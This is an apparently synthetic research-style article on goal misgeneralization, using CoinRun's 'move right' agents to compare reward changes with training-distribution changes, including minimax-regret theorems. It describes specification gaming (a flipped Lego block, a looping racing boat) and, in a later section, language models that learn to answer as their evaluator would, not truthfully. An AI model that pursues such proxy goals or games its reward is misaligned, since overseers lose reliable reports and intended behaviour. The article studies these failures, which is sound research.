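# Reward interventions versus training-distribution interventions in goal misgeneralization experiments

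## The CoinRun failure and the two ways to retrain

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there, even though its designers rewarded it correctly during training. Most experiments on it use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and the standard example comes from a small video game called CoinRun. An experimenter who finds such a failure can retrain the system with a different reward, or keep the reward and change the mix of training situations. Researchers have tried both, in games and in language models. Fixing the system with a new reward is weaker evidence that the old reward was bad than people often assume.

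### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts inside an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot arm, and receives numbers as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual loop, in which the agent observes its surroundings, its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over chance. The agent learns by trial and error. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the actions that earned more reward. Many environments generate a new instance, or level, for each attempt, so the average runs over levels as well.

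The reward function assigns a number to whatever the agent does in any situation the environment could produce, including those that never come up in training. The agent has no access to this function. It learns from its training rewards, which are the numbers it receives in the levels it visits.

### A game with the coin always in the same place

Researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun in 2018 to measure whether agents can apply a skill to levels they have never played. Researchers in the field usually trained and tested agents on the same levels, which makes it hard to tell skill from memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) describe the rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the agent on contact. The only reward is a fixed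 positive one for collecting the coin. The level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from one of about four billion seed numbers, so an experimenter can train on one set of levels and test on another.

The features that CoinRun's generator varies turned out to matter a good deal. OpenAI later put a revised CoinRun into Procgen, a suite of 16 games with machine-generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues write that the CoinRun generator controls the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles. The list doesn't include the coin's position, which was harmless for the designers' purpose because the coin was also at the far right in their test levels.

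In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun, where the coin is always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level and is worth a reward of 10. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. An agent that runs past the coin to the far wall earns zero, though the same run would have earned 10 in training.

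Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agents learned something like "move right" rather than the intended "get the coin". To test whether the agent was instead heading for the tall wall at the end, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall". The failure does not seem specific to one training set-up. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced it in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different learning algorithm and network. Their agent, trained with the coin at the end and tested with it in the middle, typically ignored the coin and ran to the end.

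*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the designers had specified the goal correctly. But in every training level, running right also led to the coin. "Move right" is here a proxy goal, meaning one that earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A level with the coin halfway along, off the agent's usual path, is a distinguishing level, because an agent that pursues the proxy goal there earns clearly less of the intended reward than one that pursues the coin. The original training levels included no distinguishing levels.

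Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves and fails on anything new. Some proxy must also track the intended goal during training and diverge from it afterward. CoinRun met both conditions because its levels varied in everything that affects running and jumping, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Even when both conditions hold, whether an agent learns the proxy depends on which goal is easier for its network and learning algorithm to learn, and in CoinRun that was apparently "move right".

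### Goal misgeneralization and the failures it resembles

Shah and colleagues give the more demanding definition of goal misgeneralization, and it is the more useful one for thinking about repairs. On their account it occurs when, in the test setting, three things are true of a trained model:

- its capabilities include those it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
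- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a short extra training run, gets it to do the task well much faster than training from scratch would. They call this definition provisional. They consider a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, without any tuning. This description does not imply that the network contains a representation of a goal or anything like a desire.

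Langosco and colleagues define the failure by low reward in the test environment together with behaviour that looks more like the work of an agent optimizing some reward function than like the output of a mechanical, unoptimized policy. The difference between the definitions is easiest to see in a made-up case. Suppose the moved coin lies on a ledge that takes a kind of jump the agent never learned, and the agent runs past it to the wall. By the definition of Langosco and colleagues this is goal misgeneralization, since the agent scores badly while acting purposefully. By that of Shah and colleagues it isn't, because the agent could not have fetched the coin anyway. For someone about to retrain the agent, the distinction has practical weight: in this case the agent has to acquire a skill, whereas the ordinary CoinRun agent already has the running and dodging it needs and has to use them for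 something else. (That the ordinary agent could fetch a moved coin after a little tuning is an inference from how well it moves, though a fairly safe one.)

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent formal definition that drops the tuning test and uses optimal behaviour instead. Under this definition, an agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective on the training distributions, but on new distributions is optimal for some other objective and does very badly on the original one. This definition is mathematically cleaner, but it describes an idealized agent that no experiment produces.

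In a capability failure, the agent loses its competence too. Shah and colleagues give an example from a 3D world where an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. No goal, intended or otherwise, explains that behaviour. The two kinds of failure also differ in how much harm they can do. An agent that acts incoherently usually achieves little, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can end up with a worse result than random behaviour.

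In reward misspecification the fault lies in the reward function, which pays for behaviour the designers do not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the agent was not touching the block. Picking up a block and placing it on another is fairly hard. The agent flipped the red block over, which left the bottom face on top, and collected its reward. (A better-known case, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is a racing boat that circled a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the race.)

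Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function the agent trained on. The block-flipping agent scores well because its reward function rewards flipping, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly because its reward function rewards reaching the coin, which the agent has left behind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes an incorrect specification from an underspecified one, where several goals fit the specification on the training data but differ on new data. Some real cases are harder to classify, partly because writers disagree about what belongs to the specification. Krakovna and colleagues, for instance, include the choice of training environment.

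### Three ingredients and two interventions

A training run has an environment, a reward function and a training distribution. The environment consists of the game's rules and every level it could present. The reward function determines what earns reward. The training distribution sets how likely the agent is to get each level on an attempt, and it can heavily favor some levels and exclude others.

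Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, keep these apart in their notation. They write $\theta$ for a level, $\Lambda$ for the distribution over levels, $R$ for the reward function and $\pi$ for the policy. The quantity that ordinary training tries to make as large as possible is then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]\right]$$

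Here $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ assigns to step $t$, given the state of the game, the agent's action and the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula gives the average total discounted reward the policy earns on levels drawn from the training distribution. It depends on the environment through the rules that take the game from one state to the next.

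Since $R$ and $\Lambda$ are separate terms, an experimenter can change either one without changing the other. In a reward intervention, the experimenter retrains the agent with a changed reward function on the same training distribution. In a distribution intervention, the experimenter keeps the reward function and retrains the agent on a changed training distribution.

The Lego case shows what a reward intervention would look like. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Adding these requirements changes what earns reward but leaves the blocks, the arm and the starting positions unchanged. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues changed the training distribution instead. They kept the reward at 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, but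 placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

Moving the coin is an intervention on $\Lambda$, even though the experimenters had to modify the game's code to do it. The stock generator always puts the coin at the far right, but in the notation above, levels with the coin elsewhere already belong to the environment, and the original training distribution gives them probability zero. The modified generator gives them positive probability and leaves gravity, obstacles and the value of a coin unchanged.

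Both interventions also hold the learning algorithm and the network fixed, although a developer could change those too. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as an objective, a procedure for sampling training data and an algorithm, and a developer can change any of the three. The original CoinRun study found that standard methods against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, helped agents on unseen levels without changing the reward or the set of training levels. If an experimenter changes the reward and the algorithm together and the agent improves, they cannot tell whether the new reward caused the improvement.

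The same scheme applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Prompts or tasks take the place of levels, and the reward comes from a rule that scores the model's answers, such as an automatic correctness check or a second model trained on human ratings. Changing the scoring rule is a reward intervention, and changing the mix of prompts is a distribution intervention.

### Reading a repair backwards

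A change that repairs the agent may not show what was wrong. Success with new levels does not by itself show that the old reward was fine and the agent had misgeneralized, and success with a new reward does not by itself show that the old reward was faulty.

Changes to the training distribution addressed two different failures in CoinRun. In the original study, where the coin never moved, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels, and agents with an unlimited supply of levels did best. The problem there was competence, and training on more levels reduced it. In the later experiment, the agents were competent but had the wrong goal, and training on a few levels of a different kind largely corrected it.

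A reward intervention could also work when the original reward function was correct. In CoinRun, a few training levels might already have the coin in an unusual place, but too few to stop the agent from just running right. If an experimenter raised the reward for coins in those levels enough, the agent might well learn to fetch the coin, even though the original reward function already rewarded only getting the coin.

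## Theory: what each intervention can and cannot change

### A level with two ends

A game much smaller than CoinRun is enough to compare the two interventions. Each level is a corridor with a side branch, and the episode stops when the agent reaches the far right or the end of the branch. The coin is at the end of the branch in a fraction α of levels and at the far right in the rest. The agent can see the coin and might follow one of two policies. Under "go right" it runs to the far right in every level, and under "go to the coin" it runs to whichever end has the coin.

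The correct reward function gives 1 for reaching the coin. The wrong one gives 1 for reaching the far right, wherever the coin is. Ignoring discounting, a policy's average return is the share of levels in which it receives the reward. Under the correct reward, "go to the coin" has an average return of 1 and "go right" has an average return of 1 − α. Under the wrong reward, these values are reversed.

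| Reward function | Coin on the side branch | Return of "go right" | Return of "go to the coin" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | never (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Wrong | never (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Correct | in 2% of levels (α = 0.02) | 0.98 | 1 | "go to the coin" |
| Wrong | in 2% of levels (α = 0.02) | 1 | 0.98 | "go right" |

At α = 0 all four returns are equal, so swapping the reward functions has no effect on them. At α = 0.02 the better policy's return is higher by 0.02, and the reward function determines which policy is better.

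Suppose a trained agent runs past coins on the side branch. If the reward was correct but the coin was never on the branch in training, as in CoinRun, a distribution intervention helps. Moving the coin there in 2% of levels makes "go to the coin" score higher than "go right" instead of tying with it. If the reward was wrong and the coin was already on the branch in 2% of levels, only a reward intervention helps. Adding more such levels makes the problem worse, because the lead of "go right" grows to 0.1 at α = 0.1.

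If the reward was wrong and the coin never lay on the branch, the agent needs both a corrected reward and levels with the coin there. Correcting only the reward leaves "go right" and "get the coin" earning the same reward in training, while moving only the coin lets "go right" earn more. An experimenter who tried each change separately would see both fail and might wrongly conclude that neither the reward nor the levels contributed to the problem.

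Under the correct reward, the lead of "go to the coin" is α, the fraction of levels with the coin on the branch, multiplied by the reward for a coin there. An experimenter could therefore also increase the lead by raising that reward. At α = 0.02, a reward of 5 gives a lead of 0.1, the same as keeping the reward at 1 and putting the coin on the branch in 10% of levels. At α = 0, the lead is zero however large the reward.

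### Rewards the agent never receives

At α = 0 the coin is always at the far right, so both reward functions give 1 for the far right and 0 for the branch. They therefore agree on everything the agent could do, not only on average. Shah and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning algorithms train on transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. With such an algorithm, two runs with the same random seed, whose reward functions differ only in levels the agent never visits, would process identical transitions and produce the same network.

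"Go right" and "go to the coin" produce identical behaviour in every level with the coin at the far right, so any reward function that scores behaviour must give them the same reward. This would remain true if the designers also rewarded speed or jumping. Such a change could affect which policy the agent learns, because early in training the agent follows neither and the new rewards would change how its behaviour develops.

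This argument assumes that the agent learned a policy from the rewards it received. It does not apply to an agent that has the reward function itself and plans with it in each new situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target and expects it to cross grass and dirt. Her reward function ignores lava because she never thought of it. Adding a lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour in her training maps, which contain no lava. But the robot plans its route through each new map by optimizing the reward function, so it goes straight through lava that a penalty would have made it avoid. A CoinRun agent has no access to its reward function, so its behaviour on a new level depends on what it learned from the old ones.

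An agent may also never encounter some of the levels in its training distribution. With α = 0.02, a run of 50 levels contains no branch level about 36% of the time. This hardly matters for an agent that plays a huge number of levels, but it could matter in a short training run on a small set of tasks.

### Distinguishing levels, formally

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this picture into definitions that apply to any game with levels. They write $R$ for the true goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal, both of them reward functions, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy π in level θ when $R$ does the scoring. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the true goal:

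$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than a constant C below the best possible. In the two-ended game, levels with the coin at the far right are non-distinguishing. Levels with the coin on the branch are C-distinguishing for any C below 1, because "go right" earns 0 there and the best policy earns 1.

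The definitions deliberately depend only on whether pursuing the proxy reduces true reward, not on whether pursuing the true goal reduces proxy reward, because only the former can push an agent away from the proxy during training. They also require only that some proxy-optimal policy does badly on the true goal. In one test game, a mouse in a maze should find cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top-left corner. If walls seal off the corner, every policy earns zero proxy reward, so every policy is proxy-optimal, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing even though an agent might well collect the cheese.

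Deployment, when people use the agent after training, has its own mix of levels. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing in both. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then almost never loses reward for pursuing the proxy until it is deployed.

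### Theorem 1: a small share may not be enough

In the table, a correct reward and a 2% share make "go to the coin" the better policy, but by only 0.02. Real training has finite time and data, so it rarely finds the exact best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. They also scale the returns for both goals to lie between 0 and 1.

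By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy within the tolerance on the training levels is fully optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof builds the bad policy. In every distinguishing level, let it follow a proxy-optimal policy that falls short by more than C, and in every other level let it follow any proxy-optimal policy. In non-distinguishing levels it then earns the best true return, by definition. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1, and those levels make up a share α of training. So

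$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\alpha\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon$$

which puts the policy within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels, for a total loss of more than βC.

In the two-ended game with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the policy "go right" earns 0.98 in training and passes. If 90% of deployment levels have the coin on the branch, "go right" earns 0.1 in deployment, while "go to the coin" earns 1.

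The condition α ≤ ε also holds when both are zero, so even perfect optimization doesn't rule out misgeneralization when training contains no distinguishing levels. When α is above zero, an experimenter can break this condition by adding distinguishing levels or by optimizing better. The proof suggests that a share of ε/C would suffice, because the policy constructed in the proof loses more than αC in training and so falls outside the tolerance once α reaches that value. Between ε and ε/C, the outcome depends on how much return pursuing the proxy loses in the particular levels. Nobody knows these thresholds beforehand, though, because ε is whatever shortfall a given training run leaves. In the paper's maze games, the share of distinguishing levels that training needed varied from game to game.

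### Which policy training finds

Theorem 1 proves that a bad policy is available, but not that training will produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize a possibility and leave inductive bias out of the model. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues attribute the choice between such solutions to inductive bias and chance, such as the random weights a network starts with.

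Simplicity is the usual suspect. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give it a mathematical form. They study an idealized learner that spreads probability over all policies and updates as attempts come in. Two quantities determine where the probability gathers. One is regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own. The other is a measure of complexity, written λ, which is higher when fewer nearby settings of the network's weights work almost as well. After n attempts, a simpler policy with more regret still beats a more complex one with less regret as long as

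$$\Delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\Delta G$$

where Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG the difference in regret.

As an illustration of the formula, suppose that in the two-ended game "go to the coin" is 10 units more complex than "go right". With a correct reward, the regret gap is α. The learner then switches to "go to the coin" after roughly 650 attempts at α = 0.1 and roughly 4,200 at α = 0.02. At α = 0, the formula's right-hand side is always zero, so the learner never switches. On this account, a distribution intervention works by reducing the number of attempts before the switch.

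Elliott and colleagues checked the general pattern in a simplified, wall-free version of the cheese game, with the cheese placed uniformly at random in 60% of training levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later went directly to the cheese. Across 25 trained agents, estimated complexity averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages. Stopping a run in the second stage would have produced a corner-seeking agent despite a correct reward and plenty of levels that distinguished the cheese from the corner. It remains unclear how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner, so the formula is better for explaining why rare levels change behavior slowly than for calculating how many an experimenter needs.

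Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict the outcome from the training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. The maze contained no other object, so "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward, which makes this an α = 0 case with several proxies. They then put pairs of objects in 276 kinds of test maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually counted for more than colour. A model with a few hidden variables, updated by simulating training, predicted these preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to.

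They also found that when an agent was trained on one object and then on another, it kept its preference for features of the earlier object, even those that had no part in the later goal. Theorem 1 does not explain this, because it concerns the set of acceptable policies and does not account for the order in which an agent learned things. Experimenters therefore have reason to report whether a repair continued training the faulty agent or started with a new one, since a faulty agent may carry its proxy into the new training wherever the new levels do not penalize it.

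### Regret and Theorem 2

An experimenter who knows the proxy can add levels that expose it. Without that knowledge, it would help to have a way of finding such levels automatically, and regret provides one. For a single level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it as

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In the two-ended game, "go right" has regret 0 when the coin is at the far right and 1 when the coin is on the branch. "Go to the coin" has regret 0 everywhere.

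Averaged over a fixed training distribution, regret adds nothing new. The best achievable return doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so making average regret small is the same as making average return large. The difference appears when the distribution responds to the agent. Under the minimax expected regret objective, a second algorithm called the adversary picks the level distribution on which the current policy has the highest regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is mildest:

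$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The adversary would respond to "go right" by filling training with branch levels, which would raise regret from 0.02 to 1. This is a training-distribution intervention because the reward function does not change.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the deployment distribution. Neither α nor β appears in the guarantee. The proof first bounds a policy's regret in deployment by its worst-case regret, since the adversary could have picked the deployment distribution. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that sees which level it is in can act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in deployment.

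Regret works better here than low return would. An adversary that looked for the lowest scores would tend to choose unsolvable levels, such as those with the coin walled off, and the agent learns nothing about its goal from them. Regret is zero in these levels because the best possible return is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest return can still permit goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low maximum return. They also prove a converse to Theorem 2, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

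The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level. Suppose the coin in the two-ended game is invisible until the agent reaches one of the ends. No policy can always choose the correct end in both kinds of level. The minimax policy, which has the best worst case, picks each end with equal probability and earns an average return of 0.5. If 90% of deployment levels have the coin on the branch, always taking the branch would earn 0.9. The minimax policy earns 0.4 less, which is exactly the loss that the extended theorem for partly visible levels allows.

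Theorem 2 also assumes an adversary that can reach every level and finds the worst distribution. If the adversary falls short of the worst case by some amount, the guarantee loosens by the same amount. Existing algorithms only approximate this adversary, and in experiments they sometimes fail when distinguishing levels are very rare.

### The reward must be right where it matters

Both theorems assume that $R$ is the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind their proposal. The first is that the experimenter can train on distinguishing levels once those levels are identified. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the researchers say other approaches may be needed, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The second is that the reward signal reliably favours the true goal in the distinguishing levels.

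A distribution intervention fails without a reliable reward. As the table shows, the agent earns reward for ignoring the coin in each added branch level when the reward is wrong. Regret-based training would make the failure more thorough. Under the wrong reward, "go right" has zero regret everywhere and "go to the coin" has a regret of 1 in branch levels, so the adversary would select branch levels whenever the agent fetched the coin in them, until the agent stopped doing so. Theorem 2 would still hold for the reward function in use, so it would guarantee that the agent robustly pursues the wrong goal.

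In CoinRun it is easy to accept the assumption that the reward function is correct on distinguishing levels, because a coin is worth 10 wherever it lies. In general there is reason to doubt it, because designers check a reward function against the situations they anticipate, and they often don't anticipate the distinguishing levels. In the lava story, Alice defines her reward through a system that classifies terrain. The classifier's output on lava is meaningless, so the reward there is arbitrary. If someone added lava maps to the training set without changing the reward function, the robot would learn from those arbitrary rewards.

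Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, given the maps the designer had in mind. Reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour on those maps count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down. A robot that considers several candidates can detect that they assign different rewards to lava, and so avoid it. In their test maps, such a robot went around the lava, while one that took the reward literally drove through it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a related approach with an agent named ACE, which kept learning on levels from the test environment without reward information. It arrived at two candidate reward functions. A person shown what winning looks like under each could then pick the right one, which takes a single bit of information. In this scheme, the new levels reveal the ambiguity, and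 the person resolves it by supplying reliable reward information.

### A judge that is always right in training

The reliable-reward assumption is much harder to satisfy when the reward comes from a person or a model that judges answers. Friedl and colleagues study this case in a 2026 analysis of how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the goals have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution, a definition close to the tie at α = 0. They then prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, a training method that might return any agent optimal in training may return one that misgeneralizes. The proof considers an agent that is optimal for the other goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for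 the intended goal in training, so the method may return it. The argument uses no tolerance ε, since the agent is exactly optimal in training.

Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. In one of their examples, a model labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels. If the engineer is right about every piece of code used in training, "give the true label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn identical rewards. The two goals lead to different labels only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, so even perfect feedback in training does not determine which goal the model learns. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator never errs in training but does err somewhere outside it, a training method of this kind may return an "evaluation simulator",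 an agent that answers as the evaluator would.

An experimenter might respond with a distribution intervention and add the subtle code to the training set. A second theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is an evaluation simulator. Adding harder code while keeping the same judge therefore turns a possible failure into a certain one. Unpredictable random errors don't have this effect. Replacing the engineer with a better judge while keeping the easy code would not help either, because the two judges would give the same labels on everything in training. This is the case from the table that needs both interventions, with harder code in the training set and a judge who can assess it.

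The theorem about the judge who is always right covers only training methods that do not favour one agent over another when both behave equally well in training. A method that favoured honest agents, perhaps by using the network's internal workings as well as its answers, would fall outside the theorem. Friedl and colleagues leave the search for such methods to future work.

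## What randomizing the coin did in CoinRun

Theorem 1 leaves open how small a share of distinguishing levels is enough in practice. Researchers tested this in CoinRun by moving the coin in some or all of the training levels, keeping its reward the same, and checking whether the agents then went for the coin.

### A few levels with the coin out of place

The 2% result comes from a sweep in which Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent at each of several settings, varying only the probability that a training level has its coin at a random reachable spot. In their standard set-up, an agent trains on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. The network had no memory, so the agent chose each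 action from the current image alone.

They counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a goal failure, it misses the coin and runs to the end. They measured capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the far right, and goal failures on test levels, where the coin is always placed at random. Because the two rates come from different levels, adding them does not give an overall failure rate.

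Goal failures dropped sharply when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and they kept dropping as the share rose to 20%. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported an earlier version of the experiment with shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) summarized that version on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter adamShimi read the chart as showing that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels cut goal failures to about a third.

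The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share rose. He guessed that a few misplaced coins might teach the agent that running right is not enough without making it skilled enough to do better. The way failures were counted may also explain part of the rise. The 2021 version measured both kinds of failure on the test levels, where an agent that dies on its way to an awkwardly placed coin counts as a capability failure and one that runs past the same coin counts as a goal failure. Agents with a better goal could therefore have more recorded capability failures. The 2022 version avoids this problem by measuring capability on the training levels, but it doesn't show how often agents trained with moved coins die while chasing such coins.

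The 2% figure overstates how many levels penalized running right. If the training levels are drawn evenly, 2% of 100,000 is 2,000 levels, and in many of those the coin lies on the agent's path. In a later experiment with 50,000 random-coin levels, an agent trained only on far-right coins collected the coin in 59% of them. If a similar rate held here, running right would have failed in at most 41% of the 2,000 levels, or about 0.8% of the training set. Running right would then have lost an average of about 0.08 reward per level, compared with 10 for collecting the coin.

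A second effect works in the opposite direction. An agent that reaches the end without the coin doesn't finish the level, and in the videos that Shah and colleagues published of their CoinRun agents, the level continues until time runs out. Because the limit is 1,000 steps, these levels make up a much larger share of training steps than of levels. If a successful run lasts 100 steps, 0.8% of levels would fill nearly 8% of the training steps. This may partly explain why such a small share worked, though no one has measured it.

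Langosco and colleagues point out that agents in their other experiments never saw the test environment during training, but in the sweep some training levels were of the same kind as the test levels. The sweep therefore shows that agents can learn to fetch a coin in any position from rare examples of randomly placed coins. It does not show how they would cope with a change absent from training, such as a coin of another colour. The sweep also depended on someone knowing to vary the coin's position.

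In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train an agent on levels where the coin is always randomly placed, with the reward unchanged. They used it as an "expert" that a misgeneralizing agent could ask for help. As a theoretical upper limit, they trained controllers that chose between the two agents' actions at each step. The controllers outperformed the expert even on the kind of level it had trained on. So training only on randomly placed coins had not produced the best possible player, and part of the remaining room for improvement was probably in the agent's skill rather than its goal.

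### How often a coin gets collected by accident

A randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path, so a success rate well above zero is no evidence that the agent is pursuing the coin. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues estimated the goal failure rate of an agent that ignores the coin by measuring how often the agent would collect an invisible one.

Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin in training failed less often than this baseline, because it collected visible coins somewhat more often than blind running would explain. Saying that it "ignores the coin" is therefore slightly too strong. Shah and colleagues ran a similar check on their own agent, which was trained with the coin at the far right. It earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible, and they concluded that it collected coins only by bumping into them.

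The two results may differ because the groups used different learning algorithms and networks, and Shah and colleagues' network had a memory. Neither result changes the main finding, since any attention the agent paid to the coin was too weak to make it reliably stop there. But the improvement from moving the coin in the sweep should be compared with what an agent achieves by accident, not with zero.

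### What the agent learned instead

It is still unsettled whether the original network detected the coin at all. Trinh and colleagues give the clearest evidence that it did not. One of their controllers received the raw game image and called on the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another received only the misgeneralizing agent's internal representation, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. This controller called on the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It did so near ledges, where the coin often was in its training levels. If the agent's representation had included the coin, the controller would be expected to use it, so the coin was probably missing from that layer.

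An agent that could ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take mostly asked after reaching the far wall. It rarely asked when it passed a coin in the middle of the level, which suggests that the misplaced coin didn't make it less certain about what to do.

jbkjr and Langosco had found something less clear-cut. They used tools from an earlier interpretability study, which looked for the visual features that a CoinRun network responds to. On levels with the coin at the far right, one feature seemed to detect coins. On levels with the coin at random spots, several features responded to coins, but mostly together with something else, such as a buzzsaw or coloured ground. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. The two findings are compatible if the coin registers in an earlier layer and drops out before the last ones, but neither study tested that.

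jbkjr and Langosco also ran the earlier study's published agent on levels with moved coins, and it too ran past them to the end. The interpretability study had found that this agent seemed to attach value to the coin, so an analysis restricted to training levels could have suggested that it had learned the right goal. Jacob Hilton, in a comment on their post, pointed out that this agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The test was therefore a bigger departure from its training than the moved coin alone.

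Langosco and colleagues tested what their own agents had learned to associate with reward. A PPO agent consists of a policy, or "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. The agent nevertheless ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

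The actor had learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall". Someone who inspected only the critic would have misidentified the proxy behind the agent's behaviour. This made no difference to the repair, because placing the coin in the middle of the level separates the reward from both the wall and rightward movement. The experimenters needed to know which feature of the levels to vary, but not which proxy the agent had learned.

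### Moving the coin a little in every level

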